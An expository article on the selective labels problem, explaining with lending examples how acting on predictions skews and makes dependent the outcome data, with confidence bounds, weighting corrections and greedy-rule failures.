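# Selective labels in sequential decisions: how acting on predictions biases the data used to learn them

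## What selective labels are

Data have selective labels when they record outcomes only for the cases a decision-maker acted on. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, an employer sees the work only of the people it hires. Many organisations now fit statistical models to such records and use the models to choose whom to lend to or hire next, so earlier decisions determine which outcomes are available to inform later ones.

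A candidate is any case that the decision-maker may act on, such as a loan applicant or a possible site for a shop. Accepting a candidate means taking the action that reveals the outcome, called the label, while rejecting one leaves it unseen. Acceptance does not always benefit the candidate. For example, workers on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County in the United States decide which calls to pass on for investigation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses 83,311 referrals to that hotline. The label is whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days, and the county had it only for calls that a worker had passed on. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in laboratory testing, financial auditing, policing and wildlife conservation.

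### The lender's protocol

The lender's case is the simplest to write down. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes it as a loop. Round t runs as follows.

1. The lender puts a model fₜ into use.
2. An applicant arrives, and the lender observes the applicant's features x, such as income and credit history.
3. The lender computes the score fₜ(x), here a predicted probability of repayment. It accepts (a = 1) if the score reaches a cut-off τ and rejects (a = 0) otherwise.
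4. If a = 1, the lender eventually sees the label y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If a = 0, it sees nothing more.
5. The lender retrains on the accepted cases, which gives the model fₜ₊₁ for the next round.

Valdrighi and colleagues also let applicants change their behaviour in response to the model. The loop does not depend on this, and most of the difficulties appear even when the applicant population stays the same.

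A lender can lack repayment records for most of its applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The share without repayment records was larger at LendingClub, an American online lender. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) counts 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans there in 2012, which leaves 337,277 applicants with no repayment record. Both lenders still have the features of the people they rejected and lack only their labels.

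A missing label means different things in different fields, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings. In the first, the label exists but the decision-maker cannot see it. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not know how some patients fared because they went elsewhere for later care; linking the two sets of records would fill the gap. In the second, the label is never created. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) points out that an applicant without a loan has no opportunity to repay it. In practice, somebody can look for a hidden label, but only a decision to accept can produce one that does not yet exist.

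### What a learning guarantee requires

Most of the theory of learning from data assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) all come from the same distribution P, and no pair affects any other. A lender would have i.i.d. data if it picked applicants by lottery from a stable population and lent to everyone it picked.

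Such data come with a guarantee. Let p be the share of all applicants who would repay, and let p̂ be the share who do repay among n applicants picked by lottery. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 1,000, the margin is 0.043. If 870 of the 1,000 borrowers repay, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the true repayment rate is between 82.7% and 91.3%. Quadrupling the number of loans halves the margin. The lender can use the inequality without knowing p or why people default.

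The same reasoning covers predictive models. A model's error rate on new applicants, R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), where f(x) is now a yes-or-no prediction, is also a proportion, so a sample estimates it in the same way. Picking the best of K models needs a wider margin, because one of them may look good by luck. Splitting the 5% risk of failure among all K gives ε = √(ln(40K) / 2n). Learning error is the gap in error rate between the chosen model f̂ and the best one available, R(f̂) − min R(f). It is at most 2ε, because the chosen model may be worse than it looked by up to ε, and the best model may be better than it looked by up to ε. For 100 models, this bound is 12.9 percentage points with 1,000 loans and 1.3 with 100,000.

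If the German bank's 4,000 borrowers were independent draws, their observed default rate of 4.2% would lie within 2.1 points of the true rate for the kind of applicant the bank accepts. For the whole pool of 9,780 applicants, the repayment records are compatible with any default rate from 1.7%, if no rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 60.8%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the labels don't rule them out. Mansouri makes the general point that even unlimited data from the same process can leave a question about the whole population unanswered. More loans of the same sort would shrink the 2.1-point margin but wouldn't narrow the wider range.

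In the formulation of De-Arteaga and colleagues, a model trained on such records estimates P(y | x, a = 1), the probability of the outcome for people the decision-maker accepted. The lender wants P(y | x), the probability for all applicants, whether accepted or not. The two are equal under some conditions.

### Regret and exploration

Learning error measures a model's quality after training. A lender also cares about the money it loses during training. Regret is the usual measure of this loss.

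*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives each decision the reward a(y − c), where a is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it rejects it, y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if they default, and c is between 0 and 1. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a rejection earns zero. With c = 0.8, the lender gains 0.2 on a good loan and loses 0.8 on a bad one, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. The zero for rejection is partly a convention. Rejecting someone might really have a cost that depends on whether they would have repaid, but the lender couldn't calculate that cost because it never sees the label.

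If the lender knew the repayment probability p of every applicant, it would accept exactly those with p > c. Regret is the expected reward that this informed lender would have collected, minus what the actual lender can expect from its own decisions:

Regret(n) = Σ (a*ᵢ − aᵢ)(pᵢ − c), where a*ᵢ = 1 if pᵢ > c and 0 otherwise.

If a lender rejects an applicant from a group that repays at a rate of 90%, regret grows by 0.1. Over a thousand such rejections, the lender loses as much as it earns on 500 good loans. Accepting an applicant from a group that repays at 70% adds the same regret, but the firm's accounts show only the losses from bad loans, not the profit missed on good loans it never made.

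Exploration means accepting candidates whom the current model would reject, in order to see their outcomes. If π(x) is the probability that a lender accepts an applicant with features x, the lender explores when π(x) > 0 for some x whose score is below the cut-off. For example, it might use a lottery to grant loans to one in fifty of the applicants it would otherwise decline. If 70% of those borrowers repay, each loan costs 0.1 in expectation and yields a label that the cut-off rule would never have produced. Lenders seldom share such data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of randomly approved loans from a micro-lending business. Kozodoi and colleagues know of no earlier credit-scoring studies with similar data, apart from a handful of papers by Banasik and Crook. Most researchers had tested their corrections on accepted customers, which Kozodoi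 and colleagues found gives misleading results.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

How much a lender can learn without exploring depends on why the labels are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Kozodoi and colleagues apply to lending.

In the first case, labels are missing completely at random, so that P(a | x, y) = P(a). The lender accepts applicants at random, and those accepted differ from the rest only by chance. The bounds above then apply without change. No commercial lender works like this, and Kozodoi and colleagues set the case aside.

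In the second case, acceptance depends on the recorded features and on nothing else that bears on repayment: P(a | x, y) = P(a | x). The textbook name for this condition, "missing at random", is misleading, because a lender that follows its scorecard exactly satisfies it without any randomness. The lender can also change scorecards over the years, provided that it documents every change. Among applicants with the same x, those accepted and those rejected would repay at the same rate, which makes correction possible. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of high-income applicants, who repay at 95%, and low-income applicants, who repay at 80%. The lender accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its borrowers repay at 93.5%, against 87.5% for the pool, but the lender can recover the pool's rate by calculating the rate in each group and weighting the two equally.

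That correction fails if the lender accepts no low-income applicants. It requires positivity, meaning that every kind of candidate has some chance of being accepted (π(x) > 0 for all x). A strict cut-off violates positivity for everyone below it. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the condition is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the candidates decision-makers find easiest to reject never appear among the labelled cases.

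In the third case, the decision also used unrecorded information related to the outcome, so P(a | x, y) ≠ P(a | x). Kozodoi and colleagues mention loan officers who override a good score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt), which the model's data do not include. Privacy rules can have the same effect by removing a feature that an earlier scorecard used. Suppose one in five low-income applicants has such a judgment and these applicants repay at 60%, while the others repay at 85%. The overall rate for the group is still 80%. If officers reject everyone with a judgment, the recorded repayment rate for low-income borrowers is 85%, and reweighting by income cannot lower it to 80%.

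A lender usually cannot tell from its own records whether it is in the second case or the third, because the information that would settle the question is missing. Researchers therefore have to argue for one or the other from what they know about how the decisions were made. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how this choice affects the results. Under the second case and a strict form of positivity, the paper obtains exact values for the quantities it studies. If the decision-maker may have seen information that is not in the data, it gives ranges, and only for particular measures of loss.

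### Neighbouring problems

In active learning, the learner also chooses which cases to have labelled. *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics* describes the usual setting, in which features are cheap, labels are expensive, and the aim is to reach good accuracy with few labels. The learner pays an expert for a label and has no further stake in the case, whereas a lender gets a label by making a loan and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Some lenders can also buy information from credit bureaus about how rejected applicants fared elsewhere, which gives them something close to a label without lending, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this is unrealistic for some institutions.

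In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the action taken. A doctor who chooses between two drugs learns something about one of them from every patient, but a lender who rejects an applicant learns nothing about repayment. Wei observes that one can still treat the lender's problem as a special two-action bandit by fixing the payoff of rejection at zero. However, some bandit methods use observed payoffs to fill in the payoffs of actions not taken, and Kozodoi and colleagues explain that this becomes much harder when one of the two actions never has an observed payoff.

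Writers sometimes say that past decisions "censor" outcomes, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) does. In statistics, a censored value is ordinarily one known to lie beyond some limit. If a borrower is still paying after 14 months, for example, we know that any default will come after month 14, but we have no such limit for a rejected applicant.

### Where the name comes from

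Credit analysts were working on this problem before it was called selective labels. They use reject inference, which means using rejected applications when building a scorecard. One simple method trains a model on accepted applicants, labels the rejected ones according to its predictions, and trains again on everybody, so any error in the first model can pass into the second. Another assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, and the analyst decides by how much. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a range of methods on their randomly approved loans and concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is more worthwhile.

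Econometricians call this problem sample selection. In 1979 James Heckman proposed a two-stage model that estimates the selection process along with the outcome, and credit researchers later adopted it. In medicine, a version of the problem called verification bias arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Learning theorists studied a simplified form of the problem called "apple tasting", in which one can learn whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

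The phrase "selective labels" comes from Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors, who used it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) for data whose observed outcomes depend on the choices of human decision-makers. Their main example was bail, as it was in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Both papers evaluated whether a predictive model would do better than the judges whose decisions had produced the data. Research on learning from such data soon followed. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how to train a model on these records, and Kilbertus and colleagues studied how to learn a decision rule from data gathered under a faulty earlier rule. Wei also accounted for the cost of the loans a lender makes while still learning whom to trust.

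## Two separate defects: a skewed sample and dependent observations

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lender a margin of error for a repayment rate, provided that four things hold.

1. Every borrower is a random draw from the population whose repayment rate the lender wants to know.
2. No borrower's outcome affects who else gets a loan.
3. The lender fixes the number of loans in advance.
4. Each outcome lies between known limits, here 0 and 1.

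A lender that picks borrowers by their scores creates the first defect, skew, which violates the first premise because its borrowers look more promising than its applicants as a whole. If the lender also learns from its results as it goes, it creates the second defect, dependence. This violates the second and third premises because earlier repayments now affect who gets the next loan and how many loans each group receives. The limits on the outcomes still hold.

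Either defect can occur without the other. A bank that has used the same scorecard for ten years has a skewed sample of its applicants, but its borrowers may still be independent draws from the kind of applicant the scorecard passes. If so, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for that group. Dependence can occur even when all applicants are alike and arrive independently. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses a model in which each new case is drawn independently from a fixed population, but the rule for choosing an action depends on everything observed so far.

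### Skew

If a lender accepts applicants with features x with probability π(x), the features of its borrowers follow the distribution

P(x | a = 1) = π(x)·P(x) / P(a = 1).

In the earlier pool, where the lender accepts 10% of low-income applicants and 90% of the others, low-income people make up half of the applicants but only a tenth of the borrowers. If the lender decides using only x, this mix changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

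The harm from a skewed sample depends on the model. A lender that estimates a separate repayment rate for each income group gets every rate right on average, though its estimate for low-income borrowers will be imprecise if it has few of them. A more rigid model can be wrong no matter how many loans there are. Suppose applicants at income levels 0, 1 and 2 repay at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the lender has data only from levels 1 and 2. A straight line fits those two rates perfectly but predicts 70% at level 0 instead of 50%. More loans at levels 1 and 2 would make the lender more confident in this line without correcting the error at level 0.

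### Two loans and a biased average

This example shows dependence alone. Each member of a group repays with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A lender makes one loan to the group, and makes a second only if the first is repaid. There are three possible records.

| Record | Probability | Loans | Observed repayment rate | Sum of deviations from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
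| Repayment, then default | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two repayments | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The expected observed repayment rate is (1/2)·0 + (1/4)·(1/2) + (1/4)·1 = 3/8, or 37.5%, even though the group repays half the time. The expected sum of deviations is (1/2)·(−1/2) + (1/4)·0 + (1/4)·1 = 0, as it would be if the lender had fixed the number of loans in advance.

The two results differ because the lender divides by the number of loans. It divides a good record's total deviation of +1 by two, but a bad record's total of −1/2 by one. If a thousand branches followed the same rule, they would make about 1,500 loans and collect on about 750. Pooling the loans gives the correct rate of 50%, but averaging the branches' own rates gives 37.5%.

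Grouping branches by their number of loans doesn't help. A branch makes a second loan only if the first borrower repaid, so the observed repayment rate averages 75% among branches with two loans and is zero among branches with one. An analyst who treats the number of loans as fixed, as ordinary formulas do, ignores the fact that it depends on the outcomes.

### Martingales

The sum stays centred on zero under any lending rule that relies only on recorded features and past results. Let pᵢ be the probability that applicant i repays, given the applicant's features, and let aᵢ be 1 if the lender accepts and 0 if it rejects. After n applicants the sum of deviations is

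Sₙ = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ).

The lender chooses aᵢ before it sees yᵢ, so the expected value of the next term is aᵢ(pᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, whatever happened earlier. The expected value of the sum after the next applicant is therefore its current value, which makes the sequence of sums a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can raise the stakes or walk away after a loss without changing the expected winnings. The argument assumes that the lender has no information about the applicant's prospects beyond what pᵢ takes into account, so it fails if a loan officer acts on unrecorded information about them.

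Hoeffding's inequality has a version for martingales, usually credited to Azuma:

P(|Sₙ| ≥ s) ≤ 2·exp(−2s²/n).

With 1,000 applicants, the sum stays within 43 of zero with 95% confidence. Dividing by the number of loans gives the usual margin of 4.3 percentage points if the lender accepted everyone, but a useless margin of 43 points if it accepted only 100. The margin is so wide because the inequality allows for every applicant getting a loan. A lender that rejects most applicants needs a bound that adjusts to the number of loans it makes.

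### When the average is too low, and when it is too high

The downward bias in the two-loan example is an instance of a general result. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) considered a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses which of several groups to sample, subject to two conditions. First, if a group would be chosen with a poor record, it must also be chosen with a better record of the same length, other things being equal. Second, when the decision-maker passes over a group, that group's results must not influence which of the others is chosen. Each group's expected average is then at or below its true mean, and the two are equal only if the group's results have no effect on how often it is sampled.

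This happens because a group that starts with good luck gets more observations, which tend to pull its average back down to the true value, while a group that starts with bad luck gets fewer, so its low average remains. With only two options, the first condition is enough. The two-loan lender meets that condition if rejection counts as an option with a fixed payoff.

Nie and colleagues work out a three-observation example that also applies to lending. A lender makes one loan to each of two groups, then gives a third to the group with the better record, choosing group A if they tie. If the true repayment rate is 90% for A and 80% for B, the expected observed rates are 86.4% and 79.2%. The bias is larger for the better group, so the expected observed gap is 7.2 points instead of 10.

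The bias can also go the other way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that the earlier paper's title could mislead practitioners, since its theorem covers only a group and a finishing time that the analyst fixed beforehand. They derive an exact formula. If p̂ is a group's observed rate and N its number of observations,

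E[p̂] − p = −Cov(p̂, N) / E[N].

In the two-loan example, the covariance is 3/16 and the expected number of loans is 3/2, which gives a bias of −1/8. If the lender instead keeps lending to the same group until someone repays, short records go with high repayment rates, so the covariance is negative and the expected observed rate is 69.3% instead of 50%. Reporting the average of the group with the best record also pushes the figure upwards. A lender that does all of these things can't tell the direction of the bias from the general theory alone.

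*Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that corrects for both sources of bias at once. The method gives valid confidence intervals when an algorithm has concentrated its sampling on promising regions and the analyst then uses the same data to decide what to estimate.

### Confidence bounds that survive dependence

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved a bound that adjusts to the amount of data collected. For a single group with N loans, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

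|S| ≤ (1/2)·√((1 + N)·ln((1 + N)/δ²)),

at every point in time at once. The bound is called self-normalised because the data themselves supply the scale, 1 + N, against which it measures the error. The lender can use any rule for deciding when to lend and can stop whenever it likes.

The inequality holds whatever N turns out to be, so the lender can divide by N afterwards to get a margin for the observed rate. At 95% confidence the margin is 16.4 points after 100 loans and 5.7 points after 1,000, compared with 13.6 and 4.3 for a lottery sample of a size fixed in advance. Dependence therefore widens the margin only modestly here. With two loans the margin is 115 points, which is correct but useless for a rate between 0 and 100%. With no loans there is no average to put a margin around. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the work by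 the same three authors, points out that a competing inequality fails in this case because it was written as a ratio, and restates it as a bound on the sum.

The full result covers linear models with d features. Suppose that p(x) = xᵀθ*, where θ* is an unknown vector of coefficients whose length is at most B. The lender estimates it by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Let V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over accepted applicants. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every round and for every x,

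|xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ*| ≤ β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where β = R·√(2·ln(√(det V / λᵈ)/δ)) + √λ·B.

R limits the size of the noise and equals 1/2 for labels that are 0 or 1. The factor √(xᵀV⁻¹x) shrinks as the lender accepts more people whose features point in the same direction as x, so the margin varies between applicants.

The bound can remain true while containing no information about people unlike anyone the lender has accepted. Suppose there are two groups, coded (1, 0) and (0, 1), and take λ = 1 and B = √2, which allows any pair of repayment rates. After 1,000 loans to the first group and none to the second, the margin is 10 points for the first and 321 points for the second. After a million loans to the first group and still none to the second, the margin for the first falls to 0.4 points, but the margin for the second grows to 364 points because β rises slowly with the total amount of data.

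Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers with mistakes caused by overlooking the dependence between past data and future choices. Their own proof allows the lender to pick each xᵢ in any way, as long as it does so before seeing the label. Lin and Ghosh (2023), in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, discuss a lower bound showing that arbitrary adaptive collection can multiply the error in a single coefficient by a factor of order √d, compared with i.i.d. data, where d is the number of features. They also find conditions on the collection rule under which the extra error disappears.

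All of this assumes the linear model is correct. If it is an approximation, the best-fitting coefficients depend on which applicants the lender accepted, and they change whenever the lender's policy does. Skew and dependence then have to be handled together. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) stresses that valid inference depends on whether the decision policy converges. A bound for a correct linear model cannot establish whether that happens for a classifier trained on its own selections.

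### How much the data must vary

A margin of error describes how far off the lender's estimates may be today, but the lender may also want to know whether they will eventually reach the truth. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, show that the average for a single group will do so if the number of observations grows without limit with probability one. Growth in the *expected* number is not enough. Suppose a lender makes one loan to a group, then lends to it forever if the borrower repays and never again otherwise. If the group repays half the time, the expected number of loans goes to infinity, but half of all such lenders are left with a record of one default.

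With several features, the data must keep accumulating in every direction. For the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the accepted applicants, the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, is the smallest value of Σ (vᵀxᵢ)² over all vectors v of length one. It measures how much the data vary in the direction they cover least. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest such value and measures the variation in the direction they cover best. If the only features are two indicators, one for each of two groups of applicants, λmin is the smaller of the two groups' loan counts and λmax is the larger.

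In the 1970s, according to Hu and Ljung in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, engineers generally believed that least-squares estimates would converge as long as λmin went to infinity, and several tried to prove it. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, established that adaptively chosen data call for something stronger. Their condition is

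λmin → ∞ and (ln λmax)/λmin → 0,

together with a mild limit on the noise, which repayment labels always satisfy. The least-explored direction must gain data faster than the logarithm of the best-explored one. This is not very demanding. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, and going from a million loans to a trillion only doubles it. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, restate the accompanying error rate: the squared error in the coefficients is at most a constant times σ²·d·(ln λmax)/λmin, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the lender stops exploring some direction, λmin stops growing, and the bound gets no better however much data arrives from elsewhere.

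Least squares can converge even if (ln λmax)/λmin doesn't fall to zero, although Hu and Ljung call that condition necessary. Lai and Wei gave an example in which a marginal violation prevents convergence. But *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013) describes an economic model in which people update their forecasts as they observe outcomes. There the ratio settles at a positive number, and least squares still converges. Separate groups don't need the logarithm either, since each group's average depends only on its own loans.

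Convergence alone does not justify the usual confidence interval of an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because that interval relies on the estimate's error following a normal distribution. To ensure this, Lai and Wei also required the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ to become predictable as the data grow. With two groups, this means that the share of loans each group gets must not depend on chance in the long run.

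In *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) simulated a decision-maker choosing 1,000 times between two options with the same true mean. Each time, it had a 10% chance of picking at random and otherwise took the option with the better record so far. Over 5,000 repetitions, the distribution of the share of choices going to one option had two peaks, because early luck usually pushed the decision-maker towards one option or the other. The standardised errors were far from normally distributed. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since the random picks alone gave each option about 50 observations.

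Khamaru et al. and Deshpande et al. offer corrections that restore approximately normal errors without requiring exact knowledge of the collection rule. Deshpande et al.'s method trades bias for variance. It still needs some exploration, because if the rule never samples an option, the data contain no information about that option.

Researchers who design adaptive experiments often don't check the bias of their estimates or the coverage of their intervals. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies evaluated statistical power numerically, but only eight of 35 evaluated bias and five of 12 checked how often their intervals contained the true value.

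### Correcting skew by weighting

Martingale bounds deal with dependence and leave skew as it was. If the lender knows each applicant's chance of acceptance, it can correct the skew by giving more weight to borrowers who were unlikely to be accepted. The method is called inverse-probability weighting. It estimates the repayment rate p of the whole pool of n applicants by

p̂ = (1/n)·Σ aᵢyᵢ/π(xᵢ).

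Rejected applicants contribute zero, so the lender doesn't need their labels. To see why this works, take applicants with given features x. If acceptance depended only on x, then a and y are independent among them, and

E[a·y/π(x) | x] = E[a | x]·E[y | x]/π(x) = π(x)·E[y | x]/π(x) = E[y | x].

Averaging over all applicants gives p. The last step cancels π(x), which is possible only if π(x) is not zero.

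In a sample of 1,000 applicants from each half of the earlier pool, 95% of the high-income applicants and 80% of the low-income applicants would repay. The lender accepts 900 high-income and 100 low-income applicants, of whom 855 and 80 repay. Weighting divides each group's repayments by its acceptance rate, so each low-income borrower counts as ten applicants. This gives 855/0.9 + 80/0.1 = 950 + 800 = 1,750 repayments among 2,000 applicants, or 87.5%, which is the correct rate for the full sample.

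The estimate becomes imprecise when a few borrowers have to represent very many. Its variance is (E[y/π(x)] − p²)/n, which grows as π(x) shrinks. The following table keeps the same pool and changes only the chance that the lender accepts a low-income applicant.

| Chance of acceptance | Weight per borrower | Expected low-income borrowers | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 4.3 points |
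| 1% | 100 | 10 | 14.1 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 44.7 points |

In the last row, the estimate is about 47.5% if the lender accepts no low-income applicants, 97.5% if it accepts one who repays, and 147.5% if it accepts two who repay. The estimate is correct on average but almost never close to the true value. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps it between 0 and 100%, but the small probabilities remain in the denominator of its variance. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) gives the usual safeguard for this version, strict overlap, which requires every probability to stay above some fixed positive number.

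Positivity alone doesn't guarantee a finite variance. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender accepts an applicant with score u with probability u. Almost every applicant has some chance of acceptance, but the average of 1/u is infinite, and so is the variance if low scorers sometimes repay. *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis* (2026) proves a similar result for medical studies in which patients drop out, and shows that a few patients with a tiny chance of remaining under observation can dominate the estimate.

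If the lender never accepts low-income applicants, positivity fails and weighting cannot correct the sample. Dividing by n gives a repayment rate of 47.5%, which amounts to assuming that no low-income applicants would repay. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 95%, which amounts to assuming that they would repay at the same rate as everyone else. The records are compatible with any rate for the pool from 47.5% to 97.5%. Under a strict cut-off, every borrower has an acceptance probability of 1, so the weights are all equal and weighting changes nothing. Any bound on the error below the cut-off requires further assumptions.

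Some statisticians respond to small probabilities by changing the population they study. Overlap weights, which *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) explains for comparisons of two treatments, give more weight to people who could plausibly have received either one. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes a compromise between bias, variance and keeping the original target population. Changing the population can be sensible in a medical study, where the answer may matter most for patients whose treatment is in doubt. It suits a lender less well, because it gives less weight to applicants the lender nearly always rejects, and the lender may need to find out whether it is wrong about them.

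Weighting also works on adaptively collected data if the lender uses the acceptance probability that applied at the time of each decision. Each weighted term then has the right expected value given the past, so the deviations again form a martingale. In a modified version of the two-loan example, the lender makes the second loan with probability 1/10 after a default. It estimates the repayment rate as (y₁ + a₂y₂/π₂)/2, where π₂ is 1 after a repayment and 1/10 after a default. The expected value of this estimate is exactly 1/2, the true rate. But with probability 1/40, the first borrower defaults, the lender still makes the second loan, and the second borrower repays. The estimate is then 500%. Under the original rule, with no second loan after a default, the same estimate averages 3/8.

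These methods depend on knowing the probabilities. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) notes that the work on weighting for bandits assumes a known collection algorithm. A lender that runs a lottery can record each applicant's probability of acceptance. If loan officers use their own judgement, the lender has to estimate these probabilities from their past decisions. Small errors matter most where acceptance is rare. For example, estimating a 1% chance of acceptance as 2% halves the weight of every borrower in that group.

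## How retraining on accepted cases can make a mistake permanent

Incomplete learning happens when a decision-maker stops collecting the data that would correct its mistake. For example, a run of bad luck can make a profitable group of applicants look unprofitable to a lender. The lender then stops lending to the group and sees no more of its repayments, so its low estimate of the group's profitability never changes.

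### A profitable group dropped for ever

Suppose the members of a group repay 70% of the time, independently of one another, and the lender breaks even at 50%. In the reward units used earlier, each loan earns 0.2 on average. The lender doesn't know the repayment rate. It lends to every applicant from the group until defaults outnumber repayments, then stops. This is a greedy rule, meaning it always takes the action that looks best on the current record.

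Let r be the probability that defaults ever outnumber repayments. The first borrower defaults with probability 0.3, and the lender stops at once. Otherwise the first borrower repays, and the lender is one repayment ahead. To stop, it must first lose that lead, which happens with probability r, and then fall one behind, which again happens with probability r. Therefore

r = 0.3 + 0.7r².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and 3/7 is the right one. Let rₙ be the probability that the lender has stopped within n loans. It starts at zero, and rₙ₊₁ is at most 0.3 + 0.7rₙ². If rₙ is at most 3/7, then rₙ₊₁ is at most 0.3 + 0.7·(3/7)² = 3/7, so the probability never exceeds 3/7. This is an instance of the gambler's-ruin formula, which gives (1 − p)/p for any repayment rate p above one half.

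The lender therefore drops a profitable group permanently with probability 3/7 (about 43%), and in 70% of those cases it does so after a single loan. Each later applicant it turns away adds 0.2 to its regret, so expected regret grows without limit, by about 0.086 per applicant. A lender that waits until defaults outnumber repayments by k drops the group with probability (3/7)ᵏ, which is 1.4% for k = 5 but above zero for any fixed k.

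The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the group repays only 30% of the time, the same lender is certain to stop lending to it eventually. Each loan lowers the balance of repayments minus defaults by 0.4 on average, and the lender stops once the balance has fallen by one. On average, it therefore makes 2.5 loans and loses 0.5 in total. Wrongly rejecting the good group costs more than that after three applicants, and the cost keeps rising.

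The lender also can't find its mistake by studying the old record more closely. When it stops lending, it has seen k repayments and k + 1 defaults. The probability of any particular sequence of these outcomes is 0.7ᵏ·0.3ᵏ⁺¹ for a group that repays at 70% and 0.3ᵏ·0.7ᵏ⁺¹ for a group that repays at 30%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 3/7 for every k. If the lender thought the two rates equally likely at the start, it should now put a 30% chance on having dropped a good group, however many loans it made. One more loan would lose 0.08 on average, so a lender that considers only the next loan has no reason to make it.

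Sellers can get stuck in the same way. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) reviews earlier research on a firm that always charges the price that looks best under its current estimate of demand. With positive probability, the firm settles on a wrong price, known as the "uninformative price". Sales at that price match the firm's estimate, so the firm has no reason to try another.

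### Retraining when people react to the model

The dropped group is a simple case because the lender only keeps a tally. Valdrighi and colleagues study a loop in which the lender refits a predictive model every round. Their work belongs to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. For example, applicants may pay off a credit card because they know the lender's model penalises card debt.

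D(θ) is the population that results when the lender uses a model with parameters θ. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the parameters that fit D(θ) best. A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning it is the best fit to the population it produces. A different model might still be better overall because it produces a population that is easier to predict or more profitable.

In 2020 Perdomo and co-authors proved that retraining converges to a stable model if people react weakly enough. Their condition is η = εβ/γ < 1. Here ε limits how far the population moves when the model's parameters change, β limits how much the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most η.

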